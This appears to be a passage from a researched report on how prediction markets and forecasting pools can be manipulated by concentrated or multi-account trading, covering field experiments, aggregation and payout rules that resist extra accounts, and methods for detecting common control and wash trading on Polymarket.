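In *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test on Manifold, a site where users create their own markets. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought Yes shares in one group until the price rose by five points, bought No shares in another until it fell by five points, and left the third alone. Because random assignment makes the groups comparable, the later price difference between the two pushed groups shows how much of the distortion remained.

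That difference started at 10 points and fell to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 8 points for the last figure. Without the 46 markets that had already been resolved, the difference after 60 days is 5.9 points. So more than half of a single random push was probably still in the price two months later.

Manifold's markets were much easier to move than Polymarket's election market. They had 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market that would have cost more than the equivalent of $2 to move. Prices were in a site currency that users could donate to charity but not withdraw, so other users could gain very little by correcting a price.

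A follow-up on 110 Manifold markets used a currency redeemable for dollars. Each push moved the price four points and cost $15.72 on average. The initial eight-point gap between markets pushed up and markets pushed down shrank substantially, but prices in the markets pushed up remained higher on all six days with data for the full sample. Real money alone evidently didn't correct the prices completely, and the sample was too small to tell whether it corrected them faster.

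In the main experiment, markets with at least the median number of traders recovered by 33% in a week, compared with 17% for the rest. Questions that also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus recovered by 47%, compared with 23% for other questions. Most of these differences are not statistically significant at the 5% level, and busier markets may differ in other ways. But the results are consistent with people correcting a price more readily when they have some other basis for judging it.

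Rasooly and Rozzi's model shows why a correction can stop halfway. Each trader starts with a belief πᵢ and may adjust it towards the market price p:

πᵢ′ = λp + (1 − λ)πᵢ

Here λ is the weight a trader puts on the price, not Kyle's λ. When an outsider raises the price, traders sell some Yes shares or buy some No shares, but because they are risk-averse and have limited wealth, each stops once a larger bet would be too risky. In a simulation with 11 traders who ignored the price (λ = 0), their trades reversed only about 40% of a five-point push. Adding traders brought the price closer to its original level. When traders took the price as their belief (λ = 1), the price didn't recover at all.

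The study probably understates what a persistent operator could do, since Rasooly and Rozzi made only one bet per market, but a larger push may look less credible and provoke a stronger response. They also describe an experiment by the economist Colin Camerer, who placed large racetrack bets and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect disappeared within about 20 minutes. Racetrack bettors may largely agree on what the odds should be, and the result of the race is soon known.

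### A simulated trader with 40% of the money

Smart and colleagues simulated a market with 100 well-informed traders and one large trader who always valued the contract at 60 cents, ten cents above its expected true value at the start. They varied the large trader's share of all the money in steps of ten percentage points and ran each case 100 times. The large trader needed about 40% of the money, or about 67 times the budget of an average participant, to cause what they considered a meaningful error.

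Their theoretical analysis explains how the error depends on the large trader's share. Let ρ be its share of the money, W its fixed valuation, η the true value and m the market price. If traders place orders in proportion to their budgets and to the gap between their valuation and the price, buying and selling balance when

(1 − ρ)(η − m) + ρ(W − m) = 0

which gives

m − η = ρ(W − η)

If a group holds 40% of the money and its valuation is ten points too high, the price ends up four points too high. With a 20% share, the price ends up two points too high. The equation has no threshold at 40%, so somebody who needs precise odds might worry about a smaller share. The effect depends on the group's combined share, so ten coordinated accounts with 4% each have the same effect as one account with 40%.

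In the equation, the price settles at a distorted level and stays there as long as the large trader keeps both its share of the money and its valuation, although Smart and colleagues describe the distortion as temporary. The price recovers when the trader runs low on money or changes its valuation, or when others bring in more capital.

They also tested how the market recovered from a shock when a large trader held 30% of the money and the others gave varying weight to the current price. Small or moderate weights made little difference. When the others relied entirely on the current price, the error faded more slowly and the price oscillated. The model measures time in simulation steps, which can't be converted into hours or days.

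An operator would need an enormous sum to hold 40 per cent of the money in a presidential market, but perhaps not in a small one. If the other traders have $60,000 between them, $40,000 is enough. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* found money heavily concentrated among the top Polymarket wallets, but its figures cover the whole platform, so they can't show how often one owner reaches 40 per cent in a single market.

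### What decides whether a false price lasts

Much of the disagreement is about whether informed traders bring in new money. Smart and colleagues found that a biased large trader raised the median profit of well-informed traders, which is consistent with Hanson's view of the incentive. But their simulated market had a fixed set of participants, so no new traders could enter to take advantage of it. A venue can check whether informed traders respond by looking at who trades after an unexplained price move, and whether those traders have good records and enough money to affect the price. Raw volume is a poor substitute, especially because wash trading can inflate it.

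Position limits constrain both manipulators and informed traders. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* compared daily forecasts of the 2024 presidential race by Brier score (the squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better). PredictIt, with its $850 cap, scored 0.219, while four market-based forecasts without such a cap scored between 0.166 and 0.185. This is weak evidence that caps make forecasts less accurate, because it comes from one election, in which any forecaster that gave Trump better odds got a better score. Still, a cap on each account is worrying if operators can open many accounts, because it restricts an honest trader with one account much more than an operator with fifty.

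A trader who is simply wrong eventually stops or runs out of money, but a manipulator with an outside motive may keep going for longer. A campaign that values a favourable headline, for example, can treat its losses as an advertising expense. Hanson and Oprea's model allows for such a motive, but other traders must be able to allow for it too. They may not do so if the manipulator's orders come from twenty apparently unrelated accounts, and that can weaken the trading that would otherwise correct the price.

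*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines very short-term Polymarket contracts on the price of a cryptoasset. A trader who holds one of these contracts can trade the asset itself just before settlement and move the price that determines the payout. Other traders can't correct this by betting against the manipulator, because the contract pays according to the manipulated price. Polymarket announced on 30 July 2026 that it would settle these contracts on a time-weighted average, and the study finds that this sharply reduces the manipulation.

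Traders who learn from the price make a distortion last longer, and language-model agents could make this worse. The agents in Prediction Arena, for example, saw current market prices before every decision. If many agents treat the price as evidence, one operator who moves it can shift all their estimates in the same direction. An independent forecast helps only if the agents' operators give it real weight. To detect this problem, a venue could check whether agents change their forecasts after the price moves without any news.

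A manipulated price can go uncorrected whether a contract settles soon or much later. A correction can take weeks, so a contract that settles in ten minutes may expire first. A trader who corrects the price of a contract that settles next year has to tie up money for months, and the price may move further the wrong way in the meantime. As resolution approaches, evidence about the event usually determines the price. Rasooly and Rozzi found no significant effect of their pushes on the 60-day prices of markets that had already been resolved.

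Ibrahim and Zaki note that a market can be accurate on average and still spend hours or days at a level that concentrated trading produced. Readers often have to use the price before it corrects, so its accuracy on election day is of little help to them. A journalist who quotes the distorted price probably won't amend the article when it moves back.

### The French trader of 2024

According to an October 2024 forum post, *How four accounts have shifted the election probabilities narrative*, the French trader's four Polymarket accounts (Fredi9999, Theo4, PrincessCaro and Michie) bought 40 million Trump shares in 12 days. Prediction markets that autumn put Trump's chance of winning 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the leading poll-based models did, and the economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that manipulation probably explained Polymarket's price.

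The accounts had spent more than $45 million by 24 October, when Polymarket announced the results of its investigation. According to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Says Trump Whale Identified as French Trader* (2024), the company didn't name the trader but said he had extensive trading experience and a background in financial services. Fortune (2024) reported that he had agreed not to open further accounts without notice.

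Polymarket concluded that there was no evidence of manipulation, which matched what the trader, who called himself Théo, told the Wall Street Journal. "My intent is just making money," he said (quoted in Fortune, 2024), and he denied having any political agenda. He thought polls were missing Trump supporters who declined to take part or hid their preference, The Daily Beast reported. Sethi withdrew his suggestion of manipulation two weeks after making it, once the trader's identity and motive were known.

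This explanation is plausible, and a profitable bet on a stated theory is consistent with a sincere trader. But it rests largely on the trader's own word and on an investigation by a company that had a reason to want its prices trusted. Trading records can show who bought what, but much less about why. A trader who wanted both to make a profit and to raise Trump's published chance of winning could have left the same records.

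Tsang and Yang found that the large one-sided bets drew opposing trades and produced the highest level of disagreement in their data. In their view, the market absorbed the bets through higher volume and avoided extreme price moves. Some traders also profited from price differences between Polymarket and other venues, which tends to bring the prices together. Other traders probably responded strongly because the market was so large and well known. We can't tell how much of the rise in Trump's odds came from these purchases, since there was no comparison market without them.

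The investigation also appears to have missed some accounts. The blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis later identified nine that the same person probably controlled, according to CryptoSlate's *French trader netted $79 million from Donald Trump wagers on Polymarket*. Early estimates based on the four known accounts had put his winnings at almost $50 million. An estimate of his market share based on Polymarket's announcement would also have been too low.

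## Choosing entry and aggregation rules that do not reward extra accounts

Moving an LMSR price costs no less when the purchase is split among more accounts. A forecasting pool that counts accounts has no such protection, so its organiser has to build some into the rules for admitting entrants, combining their forecasts and paying for them. Fixing one of these rules doesn't fix the others, because a pool can pay entrants in a way that gives no advantage to extra accounts and still publish an average that gives more influence to an operator with more accounts.

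### Means, medians and weights

Suppose 20 honest forecasters each give an event a probability of 0.40, and one operator adds 10 accounts that each forecast 0.90. The mean rises to 0.567. The median, the middle value when the forecasts are sorted, stays at 0.40 because the middle values still come from honest forecasters.

The median holds up this well only because the honest forecasters all agree. If their forecasts run evenly from 0.21 to 0.59, their mean and median are still 0.40, but the ten accounts now raise the median to 0.50. In general, if k controlled forecasts lie above n honest ones (and k is no larger than n), a share ½ + k/(2n) of the honest forecasts fall below the new median, which is three-quarters here. Ten accounts at 0.60 would have the same effect as ten at 0.90, so filtering out extreme forecasts doesn't solve the problem. With 21 accounts against 20 honest forecasters,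 the operator can set the median to any value.

Even when nobody is cheating, the median can miss information that only some forecasters have. If five of the 20 honest forecasters learn something and move to 0.95, the mean rises to 0.54 but the median doesn't change. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest forecasts, is a compromise between the two.

The table applies several rules to the original example. Where stakes count, each honest forecaster stakes $100.

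| Rule | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.567 |
| Mean without the top and bottom 10% | 0.546 |
| Mean without the top and bottom third | 0.40 |
| Median | 0.40 |
| Mean with one forecast per owner | 0.424 |
| Stake-weighted mean, operator stakes $100 in total | 0.424 |
| Stake-weighted mean, operator stakes $4,000 in total | 0.733 |

A stake-weighted mean counts each forecast in proportion to the money behind it. Splitting a stake among ten accounts doesn't change the mean, so the organiser doesn't need to know who owns which account. But a rich operator can outweigh everyone else from a single account, and a well-informed forecaster with $20 hardly counts.

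Stake weighting therefore works only if honest participants hold most of the stake. Bittensor's *PoS Utility Consensus*, which analyses a blockchain network that weights participants by stake, assumes an honest majority from the start. The honest side may still lose that majority, because rewards add to each side's stake. If its share of the rewards is smaller than its share of the stake, its majority shrinks with every round.

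Another option is to weight forecasters by their past accuracy. The Good Judgment Project, which took part in a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament in the early 2010s, weighted forecasts by track record and recency, according to a 2026 opinion piece in Jewish World Review. New accounts then have little influence, which protects well against someone who opens fifty of them the day before a deadline.

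Weighting accounts by past accuracy is weaker against a patient operator. If 100 accounts guess at random on ten even-odds questions, about one of them will get at least nine right by luck, and the operator can drop the rest, much as the dishonest seller in *Agent Bazaar* replaced accounts with bad reputations. Accuracy weights also don't measure independence, so ten copies of a good agent will each earn a high weight.

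### Sybilproof wagers

The organiser can also use stakes to determine what forecasters earn. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, designed a pool in which each entrant reports a probability and wagers money on it. The pool then pays out exactly what it took in. It relies on a proper scoring rule, a payment for forecasts under which a lone forecaster does best by reporting the true belief. Let mᵢ be entrant i's wager, rᵢ the report, x the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and s a proper score between 0 and 1. The payout is

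payoutᵢ = mᵢ · [ 1 + s(rᵢ, x) − Σⱼ mⱼ s(rⱼ, x) / Σⱼ mⱼ ]

The last term is the average score of all entrants, weighted by their wagers. Anyone who beats that average makes a profit, and nobody can lose more than they wagered.

Suppose forecasts are scored by 1 − (x − r)², where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Ann reports 0.8, Ben reports 0.4, and each wagers $100. If the event happens, their scores are 0.96 and 0.64, the average is 0.80, and Ann receives $116 while Ben receives $84. If Ann had divided her wager equally among ten accounts, each would have received $11.60, for the same total of $116, and Ben would still have received $84.

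Lambert and colleagues call a payout rule sybilproof if accounts that make the same report can merge, split or move wagers among themselves without changing their combined payout or anyone else's. They prove that only a narrow family of payout rules combines sybilproofness with truthful reporting, a balanced budget and two other basic requirements.

Sybilproofness applies to the payouts, not to the figure the organiser publishes. If the organiser pays by this formula but publishes a plain average, ten accounts with $1 each still count ten times. Publishing the wager-weighted mean instead gives them the same combined weight as one account with $10.

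An operator can still pay to distort the figure. Suppose honest entrants have wagered $2,000 on 0.40, the true chance, and the operator wagers $1,000 on 0.90. The weighted mean moves to 0.567 and the operator expects to lose about $167, however many accounts share the wager. That loss may be worth taking if the operator gains more from the distorted headline.

The formula also rewards entrants for copying. Chen, Devanur, Pennock and Wortman Vaughan (2014), in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, observed that when entrants disagree, anyone who bets on a prediction within a certain range is guaranteed a profit. A newcomer who joins Ann and Ben with $100 on 0.6 makes $2.67 whatever happens, without knowing anything about the event. But she needs to know roughly what the others reported, so an organiser can make this harder by keeping reports sealed until entries close. The paper proposes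 a replacement formula that compares each entrant with the combined forecast of everyone else, so that repeating this forecast earns nothing.

### Paying each account its own score

Paying every account in proportion to its score, with no wager, directly rewards extra accounts, although many organisers would find it simpler. At $10 per point under the score 1 − (x − p)², where p is the reported probability and x is the outcome (0 or 1), an account that always reports 0.5 earns $7.50 per question while providing no information, and a hundred such accounts earn $750. Paying only for improvement over the score for reporting 0.5 stops the payments for uninformative reports, but 25 copies of an informed agent still earn 25 times as much as one.

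Paying by score can also produce false unanimity. Suppose an operator's two accounts would report probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8. If the event happens, they score 0.64 + 0.96 = 1.60, and if it doesn't, they score 0.84 + 0.36 = 1.20. If both report 0.6 instead, the totals are 1.68 and 1.28, so the operator gains 0.08 whether or not the event happens.

The reason is easy to see from the total penalty for k accounts with average report p̄:

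Σ(x − pᵢ)² = k(x − p̄)² + Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

The last term penalizes disagreement among the accounts. It doesn't depend on the outcome, and it is zero when every account reports p̄. Because the differences are squared, the operator gains most from hiding disagreement when the accounts' forecasts differ most.

Chun and Shachter (2012) proved in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* that every strictly proper scoring rule for a yes/no event has this weakness ("strictly" means that the true belief is the only best report). Cooperating forecasters profit by "falsely appearing to reach consensus". An intermediary, such as a website that collects and submits forecasts, could make the same riskless profit without its users knowing. Someone who runs all the agents can do this even more easily, because the estimates are already on one server and nobody has to agree on how to divide the gain.

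An organiser who publishes only a plain mean may lose little, because two reports of 0.6 have the same mean as reports of 0.4 and 0.8. Chun and Shachter therefore make an exception for a quadratic score like this one when it is combined with an average that uses the same weights as the payments. But a reader who takes a narrow spread as a sign of confidence will be misled, and the organiser can no longer tell which agent was better.

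Even the mean isn't entirely safe. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, point out that a range of joint reports can guarantee a profit. In the example above, any shared report between about 0.553 and 0.632 guarantees one. An operator who trusts one forecast more than its agents' separate estimates can simply submit that forecast from every account.

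Wagering pools have the same problem. Lambert and colleagues state that a group maximises its expected payout only if every member reports truthfully. This holds when the members share a belief, but Chun and Shachter show that members who disagree can coordinate their reports for a guaranteed gain, at the expense of outsiders, if someone outside the group has also wagered. The total gain tends to be largest when the group holds half of all the money wagered.

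Researchers have found payment rules that remove the riskless gain, but at a high price. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, require every report to stay more than some margin ε away from 0 and 1. With n accounts, account i receives

(Σⱼ pⱼ − n/2)^k + k · (x − pᵢ) · (Σⱼ pⱼ − n/2)^(k−1)

where k is an even number larger than (n + 2)/(2ε). Under this rule a group's total pay depends only on the sum of its reports. Raising the sum costs the group money if the event doesn't happen, and lowering it costs money if the event does happen, so no change is free of risk.

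With only five accounts and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, k has to exceed 35, and Freeman and colleagues estimate that payments could reach 10¹³. The organiser can divide every payment by an enormous constant, but then forecasters whose average is close to 0.5 earn almost nothing whatever they report, so they have little reason to do research.

The same paper's more practical alternative is to pay everyone the score of the median report. A group can change its pay only by moving the median, and any move lowers the pay under one of the outcomes. However, the best and worst forecasters earn the same amount, and an operator with 25 accounts still collects 25 payments. A variant adds a payment for being on the right side of 50%, but this separates good forecasters from bad ones very coarsely, since reports of 0.55 and 0.95 earn the same extra payment.

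Neyman and Roughgarden later found a strictly proper rule that needs no margin around 0 and 1. It pays each forecaster an individual score, minus (m − 1)² times the score of the other forecasters' average, plus a term that also depends on the others, where m is the number of forecasters. With 30 accounts the multiplier is 841, so each forecaster's pay depends mostly on the others' reports. The rule also allows a risky form of collusion. If three accounts all believe that the chance is 0.5, each gains 1.5 points on average when all three report certainty, on a score that runs from −1 to 1. An operator who can spread the risk over many questions might well accept that gamble, and the published forecasts would then be far worse than a noncommittal 0.6.

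If the organiser knows who owns each account, a much simpler solution is to pay each owner once, according to the average of its agents' reports. The operator in the example then earns the same whether its agents report 0.4 and 0.8 or both report 0.6, so it has no financial reason to hide their disagreement.

### One prize and many entries

A tournament that gives a single prize for the best total score creates the opposite distortion. Krause et al. (2021) explain that forecasters can often improve their chance of the top score by reporting more extreme beliefs than they hold. For example, when an event has a 50% chance of happening, reporting 0.99 gives an expected score of only 0.51, compared with 0.75 for an honest 0.5, but it beats every moderate forecast half the time.

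*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to noise in the outcomes. Weaker forecasters often win by luck, so a strong forecaster may do better by imitating them. In one example, entrants predict a number, their honest predictions cluster near zero, and the result usually falls far above or below them. An entrant who reports a number just above or just below all the others wins nearly half the time.

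An operator with several accounts can take both sides of a question. On the even-chance question, entering 0.99 from one account and 0.01 from another guarantees the prize. Covering every combination of answers would take 32 accounts for five such questions and more than a million for 20. Long tournaments are therefore much harder to win this way, but an operator who covers some of the combinations still has a better chance than an honest entrant with one account.

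The forecasts from such an operator look diverse, so a search for accounts with matching forecasts would miss them. They also distort the published average. For example, if ten honest entrants report 0.80, adding 0.99 and 0.01 pulls the mean down to 0.75, though the median stays at 0.80. The winning account will have an impressive record, but only by luck, so the record doesn't justify giving it extra weight in the next tournament.

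SignalNet, a small stock-forecasting platform, penalises entries that are too similar. SignalNet's *Scoring v2* sets the default threshold at 85% similarity and uses a graduated penalty, because two people can reach similar forecasts independently. The rule exempts models that a user enters under the same account, which gives an operator a reason to declare common ownership. But an operator can evade the rule by deliberately making the entries from separate accounts differ, and on a question with an obvious answer, the rule would penalise people whose entries are similar because they are right.

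Some proposed contests give forecasters a reason to be truthful by choosing the winner partly at random. Srinivasan and colleagues know of no serious competition that has used the two main designs, and suggest that organisers dislike the randomness. One of the designs also needs many more questions to find the best forecaster. Neither randomness nor truthful reporting removes the advantage of entering more accounts, because ten equally skilled entries have ten chances to win if a contest treats all accounts alike.

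Their own proposal, WOMAC, scores forecasters against a combination of other entrants' forecasts, which the organiser calculates after the outcomes are known. A forecaster who said 6% about an unlikely event that then happened would be compared with an estimate of perhaps 4%, rather than with 100%. On real forecasting data, WOMAC predicted later performance better than the usual scoring did. But the theory assumes that forecasters' errors are independent, given the true probability. Each entrant's benchmark leaves out that entrant's own forecasts, but it can include forecasts from other accounts with the same owner. An operator with many entries could therefore help set the benchmark for its own accounts.

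The simple remedy is to let each owner compete for the prize with only one entry, chosen before the questions open. Owners can still submit forecasts from their other agents for the published average, where all of an owner's forecasts together count as one forecast.

### Verified owners, limits and deposits

Counting by owner requires knowing who owns each agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would give every agent in a market an unforgeable cryptographic identifier. A central directory would link it to the verified legal identity of the person or company that owns the agent, and no agent could enter without this link. The requirement would also cover agents created by other agents, because otherwise one registered agent could launch fifty unregistered ones.

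This design is for future agent economies and has no record of use. It would also reduce privacy, because the directory would connect a named person to every forecast her agents make. An employee who thinks her company's product will be late might forecast this under a pseudonym but not under her own name. The organiser can reduce this problem by keeping legal names confidential and publishing only an owner number beside each forecast, so that readers could count the owners without learning who they are. A leak would still expose everyone's whole history at once, and the directory would attract thieves.

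Identity checks also drive away honest people who lack the right documents or don't want to bother. In the 20-and-10 example, a check that holds the operator to one account lowers the mean from 0.567 to 0.424. If half the honest forecasters leave as a result, the mean is 0.445, which is still better than 0.567. But if half the honest forecasters leave and the operator still gets all ten accounts through in other people's names, the mean rises to 0.65, which is worse than with no check.

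Limiting each owner to one agent makes counting easy, but a laboratory with five distinct methods could then enter only one, and would have a reason to register the other four under colleagues' names. It's probably better to admit all five and cap their combined weight. Position limits in a market should likewise cover all of an owner's accounts together.

Fees and deposits work without identity checks. With a $10 entry fee, the newcomer who used 25 accounts to raise the average of 100 forecasters from 40% to 48% would have paid $250. The honest forecasters would have paid $1,000 together, and some would have stayed away, especially if the tournament offered no prize money. A charge on every forecast, similar to the micro-taxes on agents' interactions that Tomašev and colleagues discuss, would also discourage honest agents from updating when news arrives.

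A refundable deposit is easier on people who can afford it. Tying up $100 for six months costs about $2 at an interest rate of 4%, so 25 accounts would cost the newcomer roughly $50. The deposit seriously deters extra accounts only if the organiser can confiscate it. A 10% chance of being caught and losing the deposit adds $10 to the expected cost of each account. The deposit still excludes honest people who don't have $100 to spare.

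Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent should forfeit its bond when an independent AI overseer verifies malicious or negligent conduct. In a forecasting pool, the overseer would need evidence that one operator controls the accounts, not just that they behave similarly. Otherwise, unconnected customers of the same product could lose their bonds.

Even a perfect identity check shows only whose name is on the registration, and the real operator may have paid twenty other people to register accounts.

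## Tracing common control in trading records

When wallet owners are unverified, an analyst of a blockchain market has to infer common control from public records of who funded each wallet, when it traded, whether it bought or sold, and who was on the other side. Any of these records can wrongly link wallets that have different owners. For this reason, *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pumpfun Meme Coins* (2026) uses "team" only for a candidate group, not a verified person or business.

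### From separate wallets to groups

*The Signal Credibility Index for Prediction Markets* (Nechepurenko, 2026) sets out a protocol for grouping wallets before estimating how many traders are behind a price move. The analyst looks for a common source of funds and for synchronised trading, sets aside wallets that belong to exchanges and custodians, and then searches the remaining transfer network for communities.

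The first step in tracing common funding is to group wallets whose first deposit came from the same address. On Polymarket, that deposit is in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (2026), a study of attacks on the venue's trades, found one funder that had supplied 24,539 new wallets in five days. But most of the attackers' money came from exchange wallets, where the public trail ends.

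Exchange wallets can also create false groups, because a single one may pay out withdrawals to thousands of unconnected customers, who would all appear to share a funder. Nechepurenko lists the removal of exchange wallets after the funding and timing comparisons, but it makes more sense to remove them first. *ZAPs* (2026), a proposed system for distributing crypto rewards, does so. In a test scan, it removed 39 funders that belonged to exchanges or to bridges, which move assets between blockchains. *ZAPs* then checks how much the wallets in each remaining group differ in their activity, since a shared funder and near-identical behaviour are stronger evidence together than either alone. But removing exchange wallets also removes the visible link between wallets that one owner funded through an exchange.

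To find synchronised trading, the analyst divides the 30 days before the price move into short intervals and groups wallets that traded in the same direction in more than half of them. This threshold is low. Two unrelated wallets that trade in the same intervals and each buy 80% of the time will agree by chance in 68% of those intervals (0.8² + 0.2²). It's better to compare each pair with unrelated wallets in the same market. Even then, 100,000 wallets form about five billion pairs, so a test that wrongly links one pair in a million produces 5,000 false links. Some synchronised wallets will also belong to different customers of the same product, as in Barton and colleagues' study.

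When investigators can't trace the funding any further, similar behaviour may be the only lead left. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) encodes each wallet's history as a sequence of symbols and measures how much better two histories compress together than separately. Histories that share many patterns compress well together. The method produces candidates for an investigator to examine, and it has to distinguish them from ordinary trading programs, which also have repetitive histories.

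For the wallets that remain, the analyst draws a network in which each point is a wallet and each line is a transfer of money. Community-detection algorithms such as Louvain and Leiden look for groups of wallets with unusually many transfers among themselves. They can connect wallets that have different first funders but whose money passed through the same intermediaries. But they divide almost any network into groups, so the existence of a group isn't evidence of common control.

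A network drawn today includes transfers made after the trades in question, and a venue watching those trades live could not have seen these later transfers. *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pumpfun Meme Coins* therefore builds its network only from transfers up to the midpoint of the data.

### Concentration with and without grouping

Once the wallets are in groups, the analyst can measure how concentrated the trading was. Let Δvⱼ be the net change in trader j's position in the hours after some news. Nechepurenko's measure is

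H = Σⱼ ( |Δvⱼ| / Σₖ |Δvₖ| )²

This is a version of the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how much a few firms dominate an industry. It equals 1 if one trader accounts for all the net buying and selling, and 1/n if n traders account for equal amounts. Because it uses changes in positions, large holders who didn't trade after the news don't affect it.

The Signal Credibility Index combines H with two other measures:

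index = PR · (1 − TS) · (1 − H)

PR, the persistence ratio, is the net price change divided by the sum of all upward and downward movements, with prices converted to log-odds. It is 1 if the price moved in only one direction. TS, for two-sidedness, is 0 if all the volume was on one side and 1 if buying and selling were equal. A high index means the price moved mostly in one direction, most volume was on one side and many traders took part. In Nechepurenko's simulations, a cutoff of 0.27 best separated genuine responses to news from other price moves.

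The index failed when the simulated traders were 80 to 130 coordinated wallets that traded in the same direction without any information. Their average score was 0.399, not far below the 0.451 for genuine news, and 82.7% of runs passed the cutoff. A hundred wallets that trade equal amounts have an H of only 0.01, whether they belong to a hundred people or one.

For this reason, Nechepurenko recommends computing H both with and without grouping. For example, 100 equal wallets with a PR of 0.5 and a TS of 0.11 have an index of 0.44 without grouping. If the analyst correctly assigns all 100 to one owner, H rises to 1 and the index falls to 0. But if the analyst links only 60 of them, H is 0.364 and the index is 0.28, which still passes. Someone who saw only the index would miss the problem, but the jump in H from 0.01 to 0.364 makes it obvious. A large jump can also come from bad grouping, such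 as treating one exchange's customers as a single trader, so the analyst should check the merged wallets before drawing a conclusion.

The index also makes the opposite mistake of failing prices set by well-informed traders. When four to eight well-informed wallets moved the simulated price, only 37.6% of runs passed. Nechepurenko argues that this is justified because outsiders can't verify what a few large traders know. That's reasonable if the goal is to measure how broadly a price is supported, but narrow support is poor evidence that the price is wrong.

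All of these results come from simulations, and none of the experiments tested the grouping protocol. Nechepurenko acknowledges that no step fully solves the problem without identity data.

### Wallets that trade mostly with one another

A wash trader has to trade with another wallet under the same control, while most traders don't care who is on the other side. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2025) used this difference to detect wash trading in 67.7 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to October 2025. Their paper, *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, is the Columbia study that Fortune reported on.

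Each wallet starts with a score, xᵢ⁰, equal to the share of its volume in markets where it closed a position at least once. Closing means reducing a position to 0.5% or less of its previous peak. Wash traders do this often because it frees their money for more trades, but so do many honest traders. The method therefore repeatedly adjusts each score towards those of the wallet's trading partners:

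xᵢ ← ½ · [ xᵢ⁰ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼ xⱼ ]

Here bᵢⱼ is the share of wallet i's volume that it traded with wallet j. After 12 rounds the scores had practically stopped changing.

A dealer who closes every position starts with a score of 1. If its trading partners have the volume-weighted average score in the data (0.747), its score ends at about 0.87. A wash trader who also starts at 1 but whose partners average 0.99 ends at 0.995.

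The method then chooses a cutoff for each market, between 0.8 and 0.99, and flags a trade if both wallets reach it. For each possible cutoff, it calculates what share of the volume involving suspected wash traders came from trades with anyone else, and it picks the cutoff with the smallest share. If no cutoff brings the share down to 10%, it flags nothing in that market. This avoids flagging the dealer in the example, who scores above 0.8 but trades mainly with the public.

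In a market on whether the Republican candidate would win Pennsylvania by 1.0 to 1.5 points in 2024, the wallets MAY175 and MAY176 passed the same 7,291 No shares back and forth about 90 times in half an hour, until an outsider's order intercepted one of the trades. At the start, 32.5% of the market's 453 wallets scored at least 0.9. After three rounds only 13.7% did, and just five of those had a partner that also scored that high. They included MAY175, MAY176 and a third wallet, MAY20, whose trades made up 56.8% of the market's share volume.

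### What the Polymarket figures measure

The method flagged 24.2% of Polymarket's overall volume, which Sirolly and colleagues round to nearly 25%. The flagged share of weekly volume peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024. About 30% of wallets had at least some of their volume flagged, and the widely quoted 14% had more than half flagged. The paper gives the total number of wallets as 1.26 million in its introduction and 1.33 million in its description of the data.

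These percentages are based on the number of shares traded, not their dollar value. Wash traders can trade a huge number of shares cheaply when contracts are priced at a fraction of a cent. A market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election was the fifth largest on Polymarket by shares traded, but its dollar volume was only $2.6 million. The method flagged 98.5% of the shares traded in that market.

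Individual markets also differed widely from the average. Fewer than 10% of markets had any flagged trades, and the flagged share of volume was 45% in sports, 17% in elections and 3% in crypto. It was zero in the three largest markets, all about the 2024 presidential race or Trump's inauguration, because no cutoff separated suspected wash traders from everyone else well enough. The research firm Chaos Labs, however, had estimated that about a third of the volume in the presidential market was probably wash trading.

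Simpler measures give very different results. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* counted trades with the same wallet on both sides in 600 markets in early 2026 and found a median of 1% and a maximum of 22%. Sirolly and colleagues report that Polymarket has blocked such trades since April 2023, so an auditor should find out how the counted trades arose before using these figures.

*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* excludes buyers who trade mostly with a few partners, using a cutoff of 0.5 on a Herfindahl index of each wallet's counterparties. This filter removes a newcomer whose only order was filled by one seller, which gives an index of 1, but misses a wash trader who spreads trades evenly over ten controlled wallets, which gives an index of 0.1. The network method can catch this wash trader because it also takes into account whom the ten partners trade with.

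### Checking the method against suspected groups

Nobody has a list of Polymarket wallets with their true owners, so Sirolly and colleagues looked for other evidence of common control. In one case, they followed money that a wallet named "fengchu" had sent to six others, about $5,000 each, and found a network of 1,028 trading wallets. These traded $407 million, almost entirely in sports markets, and lost a combined $511. The detection method doesn't use transfers, yet it flagged 99.9% of the volume that the wallets traded among themselves. Fengchu's own money had come through two exchanges, so public records don't show where it came from before that.

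The study assembled 18 groups using transfers, similar names, trading statistics and shared trading partners. It also tested a 2021 method by Victor and Weintraud, which looks for sets of trades that leave every participant's position unchanged. For six of the groups, the table shows how much of the trading within the group each method flagged.

| Group | Wallets | Network method | Position matching |
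|---|---|---|---|
| zhongxin | 492 | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Fantasy | 514 | 94.4% | 5.7% |
| TenChar | 43,011 | 90.9% | 0.1% |
| 81chain | 1,823 | 56.0% | 18.8% |
| TwoTrade | 890 | 8.7% | 72.2% |
| monasa | 1,816 | 0.0% | 30.0% |

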